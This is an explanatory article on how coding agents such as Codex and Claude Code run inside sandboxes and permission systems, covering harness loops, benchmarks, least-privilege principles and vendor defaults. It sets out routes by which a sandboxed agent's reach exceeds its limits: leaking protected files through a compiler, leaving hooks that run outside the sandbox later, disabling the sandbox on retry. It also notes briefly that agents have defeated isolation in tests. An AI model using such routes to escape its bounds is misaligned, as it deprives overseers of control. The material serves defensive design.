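# Coding agents in sandboxes and the permissions that bound them

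## What a coding agent is and what it is given to work with

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that lets it work on software over many steps. The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions on a computer, such as opening a file, changing a line, running a project's tests, or downloading a library from the internet. A programmer types a request, and the agent works on the project until it has a result to return. Two well-known examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

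Because coding agents act on real machines, many run inside a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files, network and resources that a process can use. The reasoning is that limiting what an agent can do also limits the harm it can cause. This reasoning depends on several premises, and judging them requires a fairly exact understanding of what an agent does from moment to moment.

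### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it. It cannot open files or start programs, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next unless somebody sends the earlier material again. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software layer that supplies what the model lacks, including tools, memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and the loop that connects them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which is based on reading the source code of eleven harnesses, uses the formula agent = model + harness.

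The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the harness carries out. Bolin (2026) describes the sequence for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a description of the sandbox and the current directory, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the call names a tool, `shell`, and supplies the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file, along with the directory to run it in and an identifier. The harness runs the command as a process, adds the output to the conversation under the same identifier, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

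The loop is small. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a teaching agent called Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of Python. Length complicates matters in practice, because one request can lead to hundreds of calls and a model can take in only so much text at once. Once a conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Ark sends the model only the four latest steps and a short list of the files it has read and the searches it has made.

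In this arrangement, the model cannot act on the user's machine directly. It outputs a tool call, and the harness can run the call, refuse it, or check with a person first. The harness enforces permissions at this step, whereas an instruction is only text in the prompt that the model may or may not follow.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a company's London branch enters the date 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and the company's order software reads it as 4 March. A programmer passes a report of the bug to an agent. The agent has one tool, a shell, which accepts any command a person could type at a terminal.

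The model first emits a call containing a search command to find where the program parses dates. The harness runs the search and returns the name of a file, `dates.py`. The model then emits a second call to print that file, and the harness returns its text. The fault is in the code's assumption that the month always comes first.

Next the model writes the command `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests. The harness starts `pytest`, which runs the project's own code. The output shows that 41 tests passed and one failed, with the expected and actual dates for the failed test.

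The failing test contains only one date, which isn't enough to show what the branch's system sends. So the model outputs a `curl` command to request data over the network from the branch's order service. The harness runs the command, the request leaves the machine, and twenty recent orders come back. Some dates are written as 03/04/2026 and others as "3 April 2026", a second format that was not in the complaint.

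Handling both by hand is awkward, and a library already does it. The model outputs `pip install python-dateutil`. The harness runs `pip`, Python's installer, which contacts PyPI, the public registry of Python libraries. `pip` downloads the library and another it depends on, then writes them to disk. The model then receives a line reporting success.

The model then emits a command that replaces the faulty line in `dates.py` with a call to the new library, with the day first, and adds the library to the project's list of requirements. The harness runs the command, which changes both files. The command prints nothing, so the model receives an empty output and an exit code of zero, which conventionally means the program finished without error. Many harnesses offer a dedicated edit tool for this step. In Claude Code, as Barbaste and colleagues describe it, the model supplies the old text and the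 new, and the harness makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file.

The model issues the `pytest` command again, and all 42 tests pass. It then describes its changes in a message with no tool call, so the harness stops the loop and returns control to the programmer.

Seven calls is about typical for a small repair. Ark averaged 7.1 over ten maintenance tasks, and in six of them it listed and read files, proposed a change, applied it and ran the tests, in roughly that order. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the process into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but warns that the three blend into each other. They do here too, since the first test run helped find out what was wrong.

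The fix exercises four permissions:

- **Execute:** start a program, as with `pytest`.
- **Edit:** create, change or delete files, as with `dates.py`.
- **Call out:** exchange data with another machine, as with the request to the order service.
- **Install:** add a library to those the project can load.

Reading has no separate line because this agent reads files by running `cat` and `grep`, though a harness or an operating system can also restrict reading.

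Installing a package uses the other three at once, because the harness has to execute `pip`, which connects to PyPI and writes files. If any one of those is blocked, this install fails. If it succeeds, the machine holds code that neither the programmer nor the model wrote, and the second run of `pytest` executes that code with the same permissions as everything else the agent starts.

### SWE-bench and the resolve rate

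Researchers grade coding agents on repairs much like this one. The best-known set is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 problems drawn from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Each problem pairs an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature, with the change the project's developers made to resolve it.

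*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes how the benchmark's builders select problems. Each problem comes from a code change that the project's developers accepted, that links to a real issue, and that includes changes to the tests. The builders then run those tests to confirm that they fail on the old code and pass on the new. An agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests. It resolves the issue if its change applies to the code and the associated tests pass, especially those that failed before. The resolve rate is the share of issues that an agent resolves. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

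One of Ark's failures shows why the grading tests stay hidden. The task was to make a program reject orders that lacked a customer or any products. Ark's patch passed every test Ark could see, and it would have counted as complete if those had been the only tests. A hidden test used a customer record without an identification number, and the program raised the wrong kind of error.

SWE-bench now has several variants. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions, correct tests and solvability. Others cover more programming languages, bugs shown in images, and longer tasks.

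A resolve rate measures only whether the bug is gone. An agent that repaired the date parser and also deleted an unrelated file that no test covers would score the same as one that left the file alone. Barbaste and colleagues make the related point that harness makers put a great deal of work into preventing destructive actions, for which the benchmark gives no credit.

### From one shell to dozens of tools

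Harnesses differ greatly in size. The counts below come from Barbaste and colleagues, who used versions from July 2026, except for Claude Code, for which they used a copy of the source that circulated in March.

| Harness | Built-in tools | Approximate size of the code |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1 | core of about 100 lines, some 5,000 in all |
| Pi | 7, of which 4 are on by default | 80,000 to 110,000 lines |
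| OpenCode | 17 | 578,000 lines |
| Codex | 25 to 30 | 1.1 million lines |
| Claude Code | 43 | over 500,000 lines |
| Hermes | 69 | 642,000 lines |

mini-SWE-agent, a research project from Princeton and Stanford, is close to the least that can work. It has a loop, a prompt template, a growing list of messages, a few limits on cost and steps, and a shell. At the other end the tools are typed, which means that each accepts arguments of a fixed form, such as a file path or a search string. Every one of Claude Code's 43 tools also carries its own rules for checking the input, for permissions, and for whether it may run alongside other calls.

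A shell already covers most of what these agents can do, so the middle column is not a good measure of their abilities. The agent in the date example read and edited files, made network requests and installed software through one tool, and mini-SWE-agent also changes files through the shell, with standard text-processing commands. A separate tool for reading files would add no new ability to such an agent, but an agent with forty tools might lose a great deal if its shell were removed.

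The limited benchmark evidence fits this. *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, mini-swe-agent's own project description, reports that the harness scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the model. Barbaste and colleagues list the scores that the makers of much larger systems were reporting in spring 2026: 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. All four scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so they cannot be used to rank the harnesses. They do make it hard to argue that an agent needs dozens of tools to fix bugs. SWE-bench also runs a comparison in which every model uses mini-SWE-agent with only a shell, so that differences in score reflect the model more than the harness.

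Tools can still help, though. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated process improved a shell-only harness. Better tools raised the resolve rate by 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory raised it by 5.6, while changes to the system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3.

The stronger argument for typed tools is that they make oversight easier. A call to an edit tool includes the path of the file it will change, so the harness can check the path against a rule and a person can quickly see what the call will do. A shell command is harder to check because it is free text and may do several things at once. Claude Code's prompt tells the model to prefer the dedicated tools so that users can follow and review the work.

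Ark has no shell. Its model can list, read and search files, run the tests, and propose a patch, which a person must approve. The test command is fixed, so the model cannot run a different one. But once the patch is applied, the tests execute code the model wrote, and an agent that can both edit code and have it run can do much of what a shell would allow.

An extra tool widens what an agent can affect only when the tool runs outside the limits on the shell. Eight of the eleven harnesses support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs and data sources. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

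### How people use coding agents in 2026

Programmers still usually work with a coding agent through conversation. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a programmer who asks for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result for the programmer to check. Barbaste and colleagues cite an estimate that 22 to 29% of projects on GitHub show traces of coding agents, and they list more than 5 million installations for Cline, an open-source agent that runs inside code editors. Neither figure measures the share of code written by agents.

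A newer pattern wraps a second loop around the first. In OpenHands, for instance, a model can judge each finished run and either end the work or send the agent back to continue, without a person writing the next request. Developers can also build agents into their own products. Anthropic supplies the loop that powers Claude Code as a software package. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the package lets developers control the agent's tools, permissions and spending in code.

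## What it means for an agent's permissions to be bounded

The effects of an agent's work depend on its permissions, the model's ability, the instructions given, and the people and programs that use its output. The case for sandboxes relies on distinguishing these factors.

### Ability, permission, instruction and reach

An agent's ability is what its model has learned to do, such as write a command that deletes a database, whether or not any machine would run that command. Its permissions are what the harness or operating system lets it do, whatever the model outputs. An instruction, by contrast, limits the agent only as far as the model follows it. The agent's reach is everything it can affect, directly or through the programs, services and people that act on its output.

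The repair of the London branch's dates shows how ability, permission, instruction and reach differ. The model was able to write a request to delete orders. Its permission to delete them depended on whether the order service accepted such requests from that machine. Nobody had told it whether to delete orders. Its reach included every customer whose order the repaired software would later process.

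Fu and colleagues similarly distinguish the model's internal capabilities, the harness around it, and the code an agent creates as it works. That code can outlast the session, which is one way an agent's reach can exceed its permissions.

Computer security has older terms for this difference. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines a program's permission as the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly, and its authority as those actions plus the effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed. Reach extends this sense of authority to people.

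An agent's reach therefore depends on both permissions and what everyone in Alice's position does. Permissions alone still give a cautious upper limit on that reach if we assume that any program that can pass something on will do so.

### An instruction not to push, beside a token that can

Many developers keep standing instructions in a file that the harness loads at the start of each session. In Claude Code, this file is `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* includes a sample for organisations with the line "Never push directly to main". Pushing sends changes to the shared copy of a project, and main is usually the branch that holds the team's accepted code.

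An agent may be instructed not to push to main while its machine holds a token that allows it. The agent then has both the ability and the permission to push, so if the model overlooks the instruction and tries to push, it will succeed. Anthropic describes instruction files as context that the model tries to follow, with "no guarantee of strict compliance". It recommends keeping them under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and notes that the model may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules.

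An instruction to the model is easy to mistake for a control because an administrator can put it in the same settings file as the enforced rules. The model receives text under the key `claudeMd` as an instruction, while the harness blocks any tools, commands or paths listed under `permissions.deny`, regardless of the model's output.

A deny rule for the push command would be a real limit, but it would block only commands that match it. A read-only token for the project would be a stronger limit, because the server would refuse the push however the agent phrased the command.

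### A script that a person runs later

Suppose a sandbox lets the agent write only in the workspace, with no network access and no credentials. The agent writes a script for publishing the company's software, and the programmer later runs it from an ordinary terminal, with their own account and credentials. The sandbox has worked as configured, but a mistake in the script can still take the company's order service offline.

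The agent's permissions covered only the workspace, but it could indirectly do whatever the programmer's account could do. This can happen even if the model isn't malicious and nobody deliberately runs the agent's code. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns about write access to shell start-up files and to folders that hold executable programs, because another user or a system process may later run what the agent put there.

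An agent may also be able to change the limits on later sessions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a session that can write to certain configuration files can leave behind new permission rules or hooks (scripts the harness runs at fixed points). Those hooks can run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code.

### A compiler that may read what the agent may not

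*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes using a coding agent on a flow solver, a program that calculates how fluids move. Research groups often complete such solvers with their own models of materials and chemical reactions. Some of these models are unpublished, and others have licences that forbid sharing the algorithms.

The solver will not build unless the compiler can read certain files. If the agent reads those files, their contents enter a transcript that leaves the machine. The agent needs to run the compiler because it uses the error messages to correct its edits. Roy therefore wanted a rule that let the compiler open the files but kept their contents from the agent.

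An instruction file can state that rule in full, but it cannot enforce it. The mechanisms that do enforce limits cannot express it:

- The container, an isolated environment in which the agent runs, limits the user account and the folders available.
- The harness's permission rules match the text of a command and a path.
- The harness's sandbox matches a path.

None of them can distinguish a read by the compiler from a read by the agent's shell, because the shell starts the compiler under the same account and in the same container.

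Roy then listed fifteen routes by which a protected file's contents could reach the model. The sandbox alone covers seven of these, the permission rules alone cover one, both cover the same two, and neither covers the other five. The container covers none, because the protected files are inside the project folder that it makes available. The five uncovered routes all use programs that the setup already allows, including the build system, the version-control tool and the compiler, which can print a file as well as compile it.

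These counts come mostly from Roy's reading of the rules and the vendor's documentation. Roy saw the harness block two of the routes but did not run the other thirteen, and nobody else checked the classification, so five in fifteen is not a leak rate. The more general finding is that a rule naming a path cannot distinguish between readers, and this does not depend on the exact count.

Whether the compiler can read a file that the agent can't depends on who sets the rules. Roy writes as an ordinary user, but an administrator of the host machine could use SELinux, a part of Linux that can grant file access by program, to block the agent while letting the compiler read the file. Even then, the compiler's output would go back to the agent, and an error message may quote the line it rejects. Roy accepts that leak in order to have a working build.

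### Least privilege, confinement and the confused deputy

Designers of shared computers faced similar problems fifty years ago. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its example is the military rule of "need-to-know". The paper opens with an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, while boarding agents can also print the passenger lists for their flights.

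The main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even to an agent that only makes mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder paired it with other principles, including complete mediation and fail-safe defaults. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Roy's setup doesn't meet this requirement on five routes. Fail-safe defaults require a system to start from no access and grant what the job needs, because a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed.

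Roy's own list of prohibitions, for example, grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, while the number of protected paths stayed at two. The last revision added no new command names but extended the rules for fifteen commands already on the list, because those rules guarded the protected directory but not the protected file.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered permissions that change. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a file, you have to check whether O'Hara can change the file's access rules, and then whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to change them. The same checks apply to an agent that can write to its harness's settings.

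Miller and Shapiro add that it is unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority. The distinction matters a great deal for the publishing script, because the agent that wrote it had very few permissions but a lot of authority.

The confinement problem is how to stop a program from leaking the data it is given. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Access controls can keep the service from accessing the customer's other files, but not from passing on the data it needs for the job. For example, the service can encode that data in its bill, because the service's owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the bill's format can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but stopping it entirely takes more drastic measures.

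Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He calls this "quite impractical" and proposes a weaker rule, that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to the bill is output the work requires, such as Roy's error messages.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the operators had given it permission to write there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler wrote debugging text over the records.

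The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler held one authority from the user and another from the operators, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, which both identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

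Roy's compiler can also become a confused deputy if the agent asks it to print a file that the agent isn't permitted to read. Capabilities could prevent the agent from naming that file. They would not determine how much the compiler may reveal about a file it has opened for a legitimate build, which is Lampson's confinement problem again.

### The argument for bounding, premise by premise

The case for sandboxing coding agents can be reconstructed as a short argument that draws on Lampson's rules and developers' documentation.

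1. The agent acts only through its tools.
2. The enforced boundary covers every tool and every program a tool starts.
3. Nothing inside the boundary, including credentials, can do serious harm.
4. Whatever leaves the boundary is checked before it takes effect.

Therefore, serious harm is prevented even when the model errs.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. Any effect the agent has must start with a tool, and every tool operates within the boundary. The effect then either stays inside, where it can't do serious harm, or is checked as it crosses the boundary. The argument does not depend on the model's intentions, so it would apply equally to a careless model and to one manipulated by an attacker.

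**The agent acts only through its tools.** The agent loop makes this nearly true by design, but an effect that needed no tool call would falsify it. For example, the agent's closing message might recommend a command that the programmer then pastes into a terminal. The argument can allow for this by treating the message as an output that leaves the boundary and must be checked. The conversation with the model is harder to handle. Anthropic notes that the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. If the provider seeing a file would itself be a serious harm, the agent must not be able to read that file.

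**An agent's permissions are bounded only if the limits cover every tool and every program a tool starts.** Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which is off by default, covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The file tools follow permission rules instead, and hooks and MCP servers run on the host without the sandbox's restrictions. In its guidance for Claude Code users, the University of Vermont says the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

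Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine brings these other parts inside. That would not have solved Roy's problem, because the agent already ran in a container that also held the protected files.

**Nothing inside the boundary can do serious harm.** This is false if the sandbox contains a powerful credential, such as a token that can push to main, or the only copy of some valuable data. In its cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the sandbox and issues narrower credentials for use inside.

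An agent's permissions also include which files it can read. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can by default read the entire computer except certain denied directories, so the agent may be able to read private keys for other machines. The danger depends on the network limits, since without them a compromised agent could send the keys elsewhere. The network limits also depend on the file limits, because an agent that can alter system files could use them to gain network access.

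**Whatever leaves the boundary is checked before it takes effect.** This premise requires the most of people, because the check must be good enough to catch serious harm. It fails if a reviewer approves a destructive script or a programmer runs one unread. It also fails if the agent sends confidential data to a permitted website. The check must also come in time, since an altered settings file may take effect at the next launch, before anyone has looked at it. Anthropic advises users who leave an agent unattended to review the paths they kept writable once the run ends.

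Whether each premise holds depends on the setup, so "the agent runs in a sandbox" does not by itself establish the conclusion. Anthropic's claims vary in strength. *Sandboxing* says that the user's system "remains secure" even if an attacker manipulates the model. *Choose a sandbox environment* says that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate risk, which is more defensible. Where a premise is only partly true, the model's ability also matters, because a more capable model may find a gap that a weaker one would miss.

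### The cost in usefulness

An agent with no permissions would satisfy all four premises fairly easily, but it would be useless. The objection to tight bounds is that the permissions an agent needs for its work are often the same ones that make it dangerous. Without network access, the agent in the date example could not have fetched the branch's orders or installed the library, and it would have missed the second date format. Lampson accepted this limitation and did not expect every program that works unconfined to work under confinement.

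Some ordinary tools fail inside a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker, a widely used container program, as incompatible with its sandbox and suggests running Docker commands outside it. Docker then works, but the sandbox no longer covers every command the agent runs. Hardy describes a similar problem at Tymshare, where new exceptions made secure programs vulnerable and new restrictions broke legitimate ones. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

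Coarse rules also block harmless work. Roy counted 64 refused commands in seven weeks. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands, and the harness rejected the whole chain, including parts that no rule prohibited.

Bounds can make an agent more useful. Anthropic argues that an agent in a sandbox can work with fewer interruptions because a person doesn't have to approve each command. Some tight limits also have almost no downside. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file. A program that receives two file names needs access to every file the user might name, whereas one that receives two already open files needs access only to those two.

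That approach works best when the user knows in advance what the task requires. A person copying a file knows this, but the programmer who reported the date bug did not know that the agent would need recent orders or another library. An agent investigating a problem discovers some of what it needs as it works, so somebody has to grant broader permissions at the start or widen them later.

Roy considers a compromise in which a trusted broker keeps the protected files under a separate account, runs the build there and returns a filtered result to the agent. Returning error messages in full would disclose the lines they quote, but reporting only success or failure would leave the agent unable to use those messages to correct its edits. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. When the protected files are still under development,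 a broker would remove the cycle of editing, building and fixing that made the agent worth using.

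## How a sandbox enforces its limits

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, network connections and hardware. A program must ask the kernel to open a file or contact another computer, and this request is called a system call. Most sandboxes for coding agents work by making the kernel refuse some of these requests.

### A test run inside a sandbox

Suppose the agent that repaired the London branch's dates runs on Linux, in a sandbox that lets it write only in the workspace. The model outputs the command `pytest`. The harness checks the command's text against its permission rules, then runs the command through bubblewrap, a Linux program that gives a command a restricted view of the file system. In this view, the command can change files in the workspace but can only read the rest of the disk, and some private files may be missing.

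`pytest` starts with that view, and so does every process it launches, such as a second Python process for a slow group of tests. A child process inherits its parent's limits and cannot drop them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists `git`, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit the Codex sandbox's limits.

One test tries to save a file in the programmer's home directory. The programmer's account could normally write there, but the kernel blocks the write and returns an error code. Python reports that the file system is read-only, `pytest` marks the test as failed, and the harness adds this output to the conversation for the model to read.

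A permission rule applies to the text of a command before it runs, and `pytest` looks harmless. The operating system's limits apply to the running process, so nobody has to predict what a test will do. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says these limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

The error can still mislead the model, which may attribute the failed test to a fault in the code or issue the same command again. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, describes the second mistake at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. On Cursor's internal benchmark, agents kept retrying blocked commands without requesting wider permissions. Cursor changed its harness so that the output showed which restriction caused the failure and sometimes recommended requesting wider permissions. Haugland reports that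 agents then recovered much better, but gives no figures.

Child processes can inherit credentials as well as limits. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox receive the harness's environment variables, which are values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. If one of these variables holds a token for the order service, `pytest` can use the token even if the sandbox hides the file where the programmer stores it. Anthropic provides a setting that removes its own and cloud providers' credentials from these processes, but the user has to turn it on.

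### Kernel rules, containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ in how much an agent's processes share with the host, the machine they run on. Sharing less usually protects the host better, but it takes more memory, time or setup.

| Kind of isolation | Shared with the host | Cost | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp) | The kernel, installed programs and any files the rules allow | Little slowdown, but some developer tools fail | Whatever the user's account can reach |
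| Container | The kernel and any folders the user mounts | An image containing the project's tools, which somebody has to maintain | The host, if the flaw is in the kernel |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Mounted folders, and the host's kernel only through an intermediary | More setup and slower system calls | The intermediary first, and then the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and any mounted folders | Slower start and more memory | The host, if the flaw is in the software that runs the virtual machine |

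Mounting a folder makes it available inside the container or virtual machine. The last column is based on how each kind works, not on incident counts.

macOS includes Seatbelt, which takes a profile of what a command may do and applies it to the command and all its child processes. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but major programs such as Chrome still use it. Linux has no single equivalent, so harnesses combine several parts. Landlock lets a process give up access to files, and seccomp blocks chosen kinds of system call. Seccomp has no easy way to tell which file a call refers to, so Cursor uses it together with Landlock.

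Cursor also lets users list files to hide from the agent. On Linux, it searches the workspace for those files and covers each one with a copy that commands can neither read nor change. Haugland calls this search the slowest part of the Linux sandbox. This method would have hidden Roy's protected files from the compiler as well as the agent, as would any path-based rule.

The two systems also differ in when they apply a rule. Anthropic offers a separate package, the sandbox runtime, that runs a whole program under Seatbelt or bubblewrap. It protects certain files, including git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control tool git runs automatically. On macOS, the system checks each write as it happens, so the protection extends to repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected files only at launch, so hooks in a repository the agent downloads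 later are not protected.

Widening a sandbox's limits during a run is harder than setting them at the start. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that Docker and bubblewrap fix the visible files at launch, while a process under Landlock can add restrictions to itself but never remove them. A blocked command therefore can't wait for approval and then continue, so the harness has to restart it under different limits.

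Containers and virtual machines give the agent its own file system. Cursor rejected both for macOS because containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. It also rejected Apple's App Sandbox, which would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. macOS could then have extended its trust in Cursor to programs the agent had written or altered.

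gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles a container's system calls in place of the host's kernel. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the documentation for Google's command-line coding agent, describes it as the strongest isolation available, but the options on that page do not include a virtual machine.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. This stronger boundary protects the host, except for the folders the user shares through it. Docker claims that its virtual-machine sandboxes leave "no path back to the host", but Docker's *Sandbox Mode* explains that local sandboxes mount the working directory with permission to read and write. An agent could delete the project, or leave a harmful script in it for the programmer to run later, without breaking out of the virtual machine.

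Agents have defeated isolation in tests, so no row of the table describes a guarantee.

### Defaults in five products

| Product | As of | Sandbox by default | Mechanism | Network inside the sandbox | After a blocked command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | June 2026 | Off | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | User approves each new domain | Can rerun it outside if the user approves |
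| Codex | June 2026 | On | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, a separate sandbox on Windows | Off | Can rerun it outside if the user approves |
| Gemini CLI | August 2026 | Off | Seatbelt on macOS, or Docker, gVisor and others | Open in the default macOS profile | Can rerun it with extra permissions if the user approves |
| Cursor | October 2026 | On | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock and seccomp on Linux | Limited to listed sites | Can rerun it outside after a model reviews the request |
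| Copilot in VS Code | 2026 | Off | bubblewrap | – | – |

The first four rows are based on the vendors' own documentation, including OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*. The row for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, is based on a comparison of six harnesses by Zhong and colleagues, which does not cover the last two columns. These details change quickly. That comparison lists Landlock as Codex's mechanism on Linux, but OpenAI's documentation from June lists bubblewrap and seccomp. Cursor adopted its current default only on 29 May 2026.

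Three of the five sandboxes are thus opt-in. Users who leave them off may still have some protection, because a harness can require approval before it acts, as Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* describes for Gemini CLI's default mode. But once the user approves a command, no sandbox limits what that command does.

The four documented sandboxes, when on, mainly restrict writing. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor let sandboxed commands read widely outside the project. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added an optional mode in which its agent needs approval to read files outside the workspace.

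Some coding agents are designed to let a failed command run again with fewer sandbox restrictions. In Claude Code, the model can retry the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, and the command then goes through the ordinary approval process. An administrator can disable this option. Gemini CLI adds only the folder or network access that the command needs, and only for one run. In Cursor, a model decides whether to allow the call, and Cursor warns that the model can allow calls the user would have blocked.

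The products also differ in which tools they leave uncovered:

- Besides the file tools, MCP servers and hooks, Claude Code's sandbox leaves out computer use, in which the model operates applications on the user's actual desktop.
- Codex's covers its built-in file operations as well as commands, but not tools from MCP servers.
- Cursor's covers shell commands. Calls to MCP servers and requests for web pages go to the reviewing model unless the user has already allowed them.
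- Gemini CLI can put the whole harness in a container. It also has a mode that isolates individual tools, such as the shell and the tool for writing files, and leaves the rest of the harness outside.
- Copilot's covers shell commands, while separate rules govern its built-in file tools.

Barbaste and colleagues consider Codex's safety layer the most extensive among the eleven harnesses they examined, because it combines permission rules, a reviewing model and sandboxes for three operating systems.

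A sandbox may also fail to start. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, though a setting can make it refuse to start. On a Linux system that can't support its sandbox, Cursor asks for approval before running commands. Cursor's choice is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because the agent has less freedom when the sandbox is missing.

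### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network, because an attacker can get around either restriction alone. Suppose one of the libraries that `pytest` loads is malicious. If the sandbox restricts only writing to files, the library can read the programmer's private keys and send them to an attacker. If it restricts only the network, the library can't send anything yet, but it can alter a start-up file or a program outside the workspace. When the programmer next opens a terminal, the altered file runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

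The first of these cases depends on what the library can read. Anthropic describes file isolation as limiting the directories that Claude can "access or modify", but Claude Code leaves most of the computer readable by default. A user who blocks reads of the folders that hold private keys and cloud credentials depends less on the network limit, although the project's own code would still be at risk.

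Gemini CLI's default profile on macOS limits writes to the project but allows broad read access and unrestricted network access. By Anthropic's reasoning, this profile would stop a malicious test from deleting the programmer's photographs but not from sending their keys over the network. Google offers stricter profiles that restrict reading or pass network traffic through a proxy, but the user has to select one.

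Even when a sandbox limits both file and network access, an exception to one limit can defeat the other. Anthropic warns that a new writable folder, a broad permitted domain or a command excluded from the sandbox can do this. For example, a user might make a folder of installed programs writable so that one tool can update itself. A malicious test could then replace a program in that folder, and the replacement would have network access when the user next ran it.

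### How memory limits alter results

Sandboxes can also cap memory, processor time and running time, and child processes can inherit these caps as they do limits on files. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Codex agents played the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, by writing and running programs. The researchers limited every agent process, and every process it started, to about 5.7 GiB of address space. Because the cap applied to each process separately, it protected the 64 GiB machine from a single runaway program but did not limit the total memory that many programs could use together.

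It is hard to choose a suitable memory cap because agents use memory in short bursts. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that running tests or installing libraries temporarily raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB. Use could change by up to 2.9 GB within one second, and 98.5% of the bursts came during tool calls. A cap set slightly above average use would therefore tend to stop an agent while it was running tests.

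Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how resource limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processor capacity to give each task. Anthropic had been using that amount both as the capacity it reserved and as the limit at which the system killed the container, which left no room for a brief spike in use. Killing the container ends the run, whereas a refused write returns an error message that the model can respond to.

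Anthropic then ran the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limits. Between strict limits and three times the recommended resources, the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

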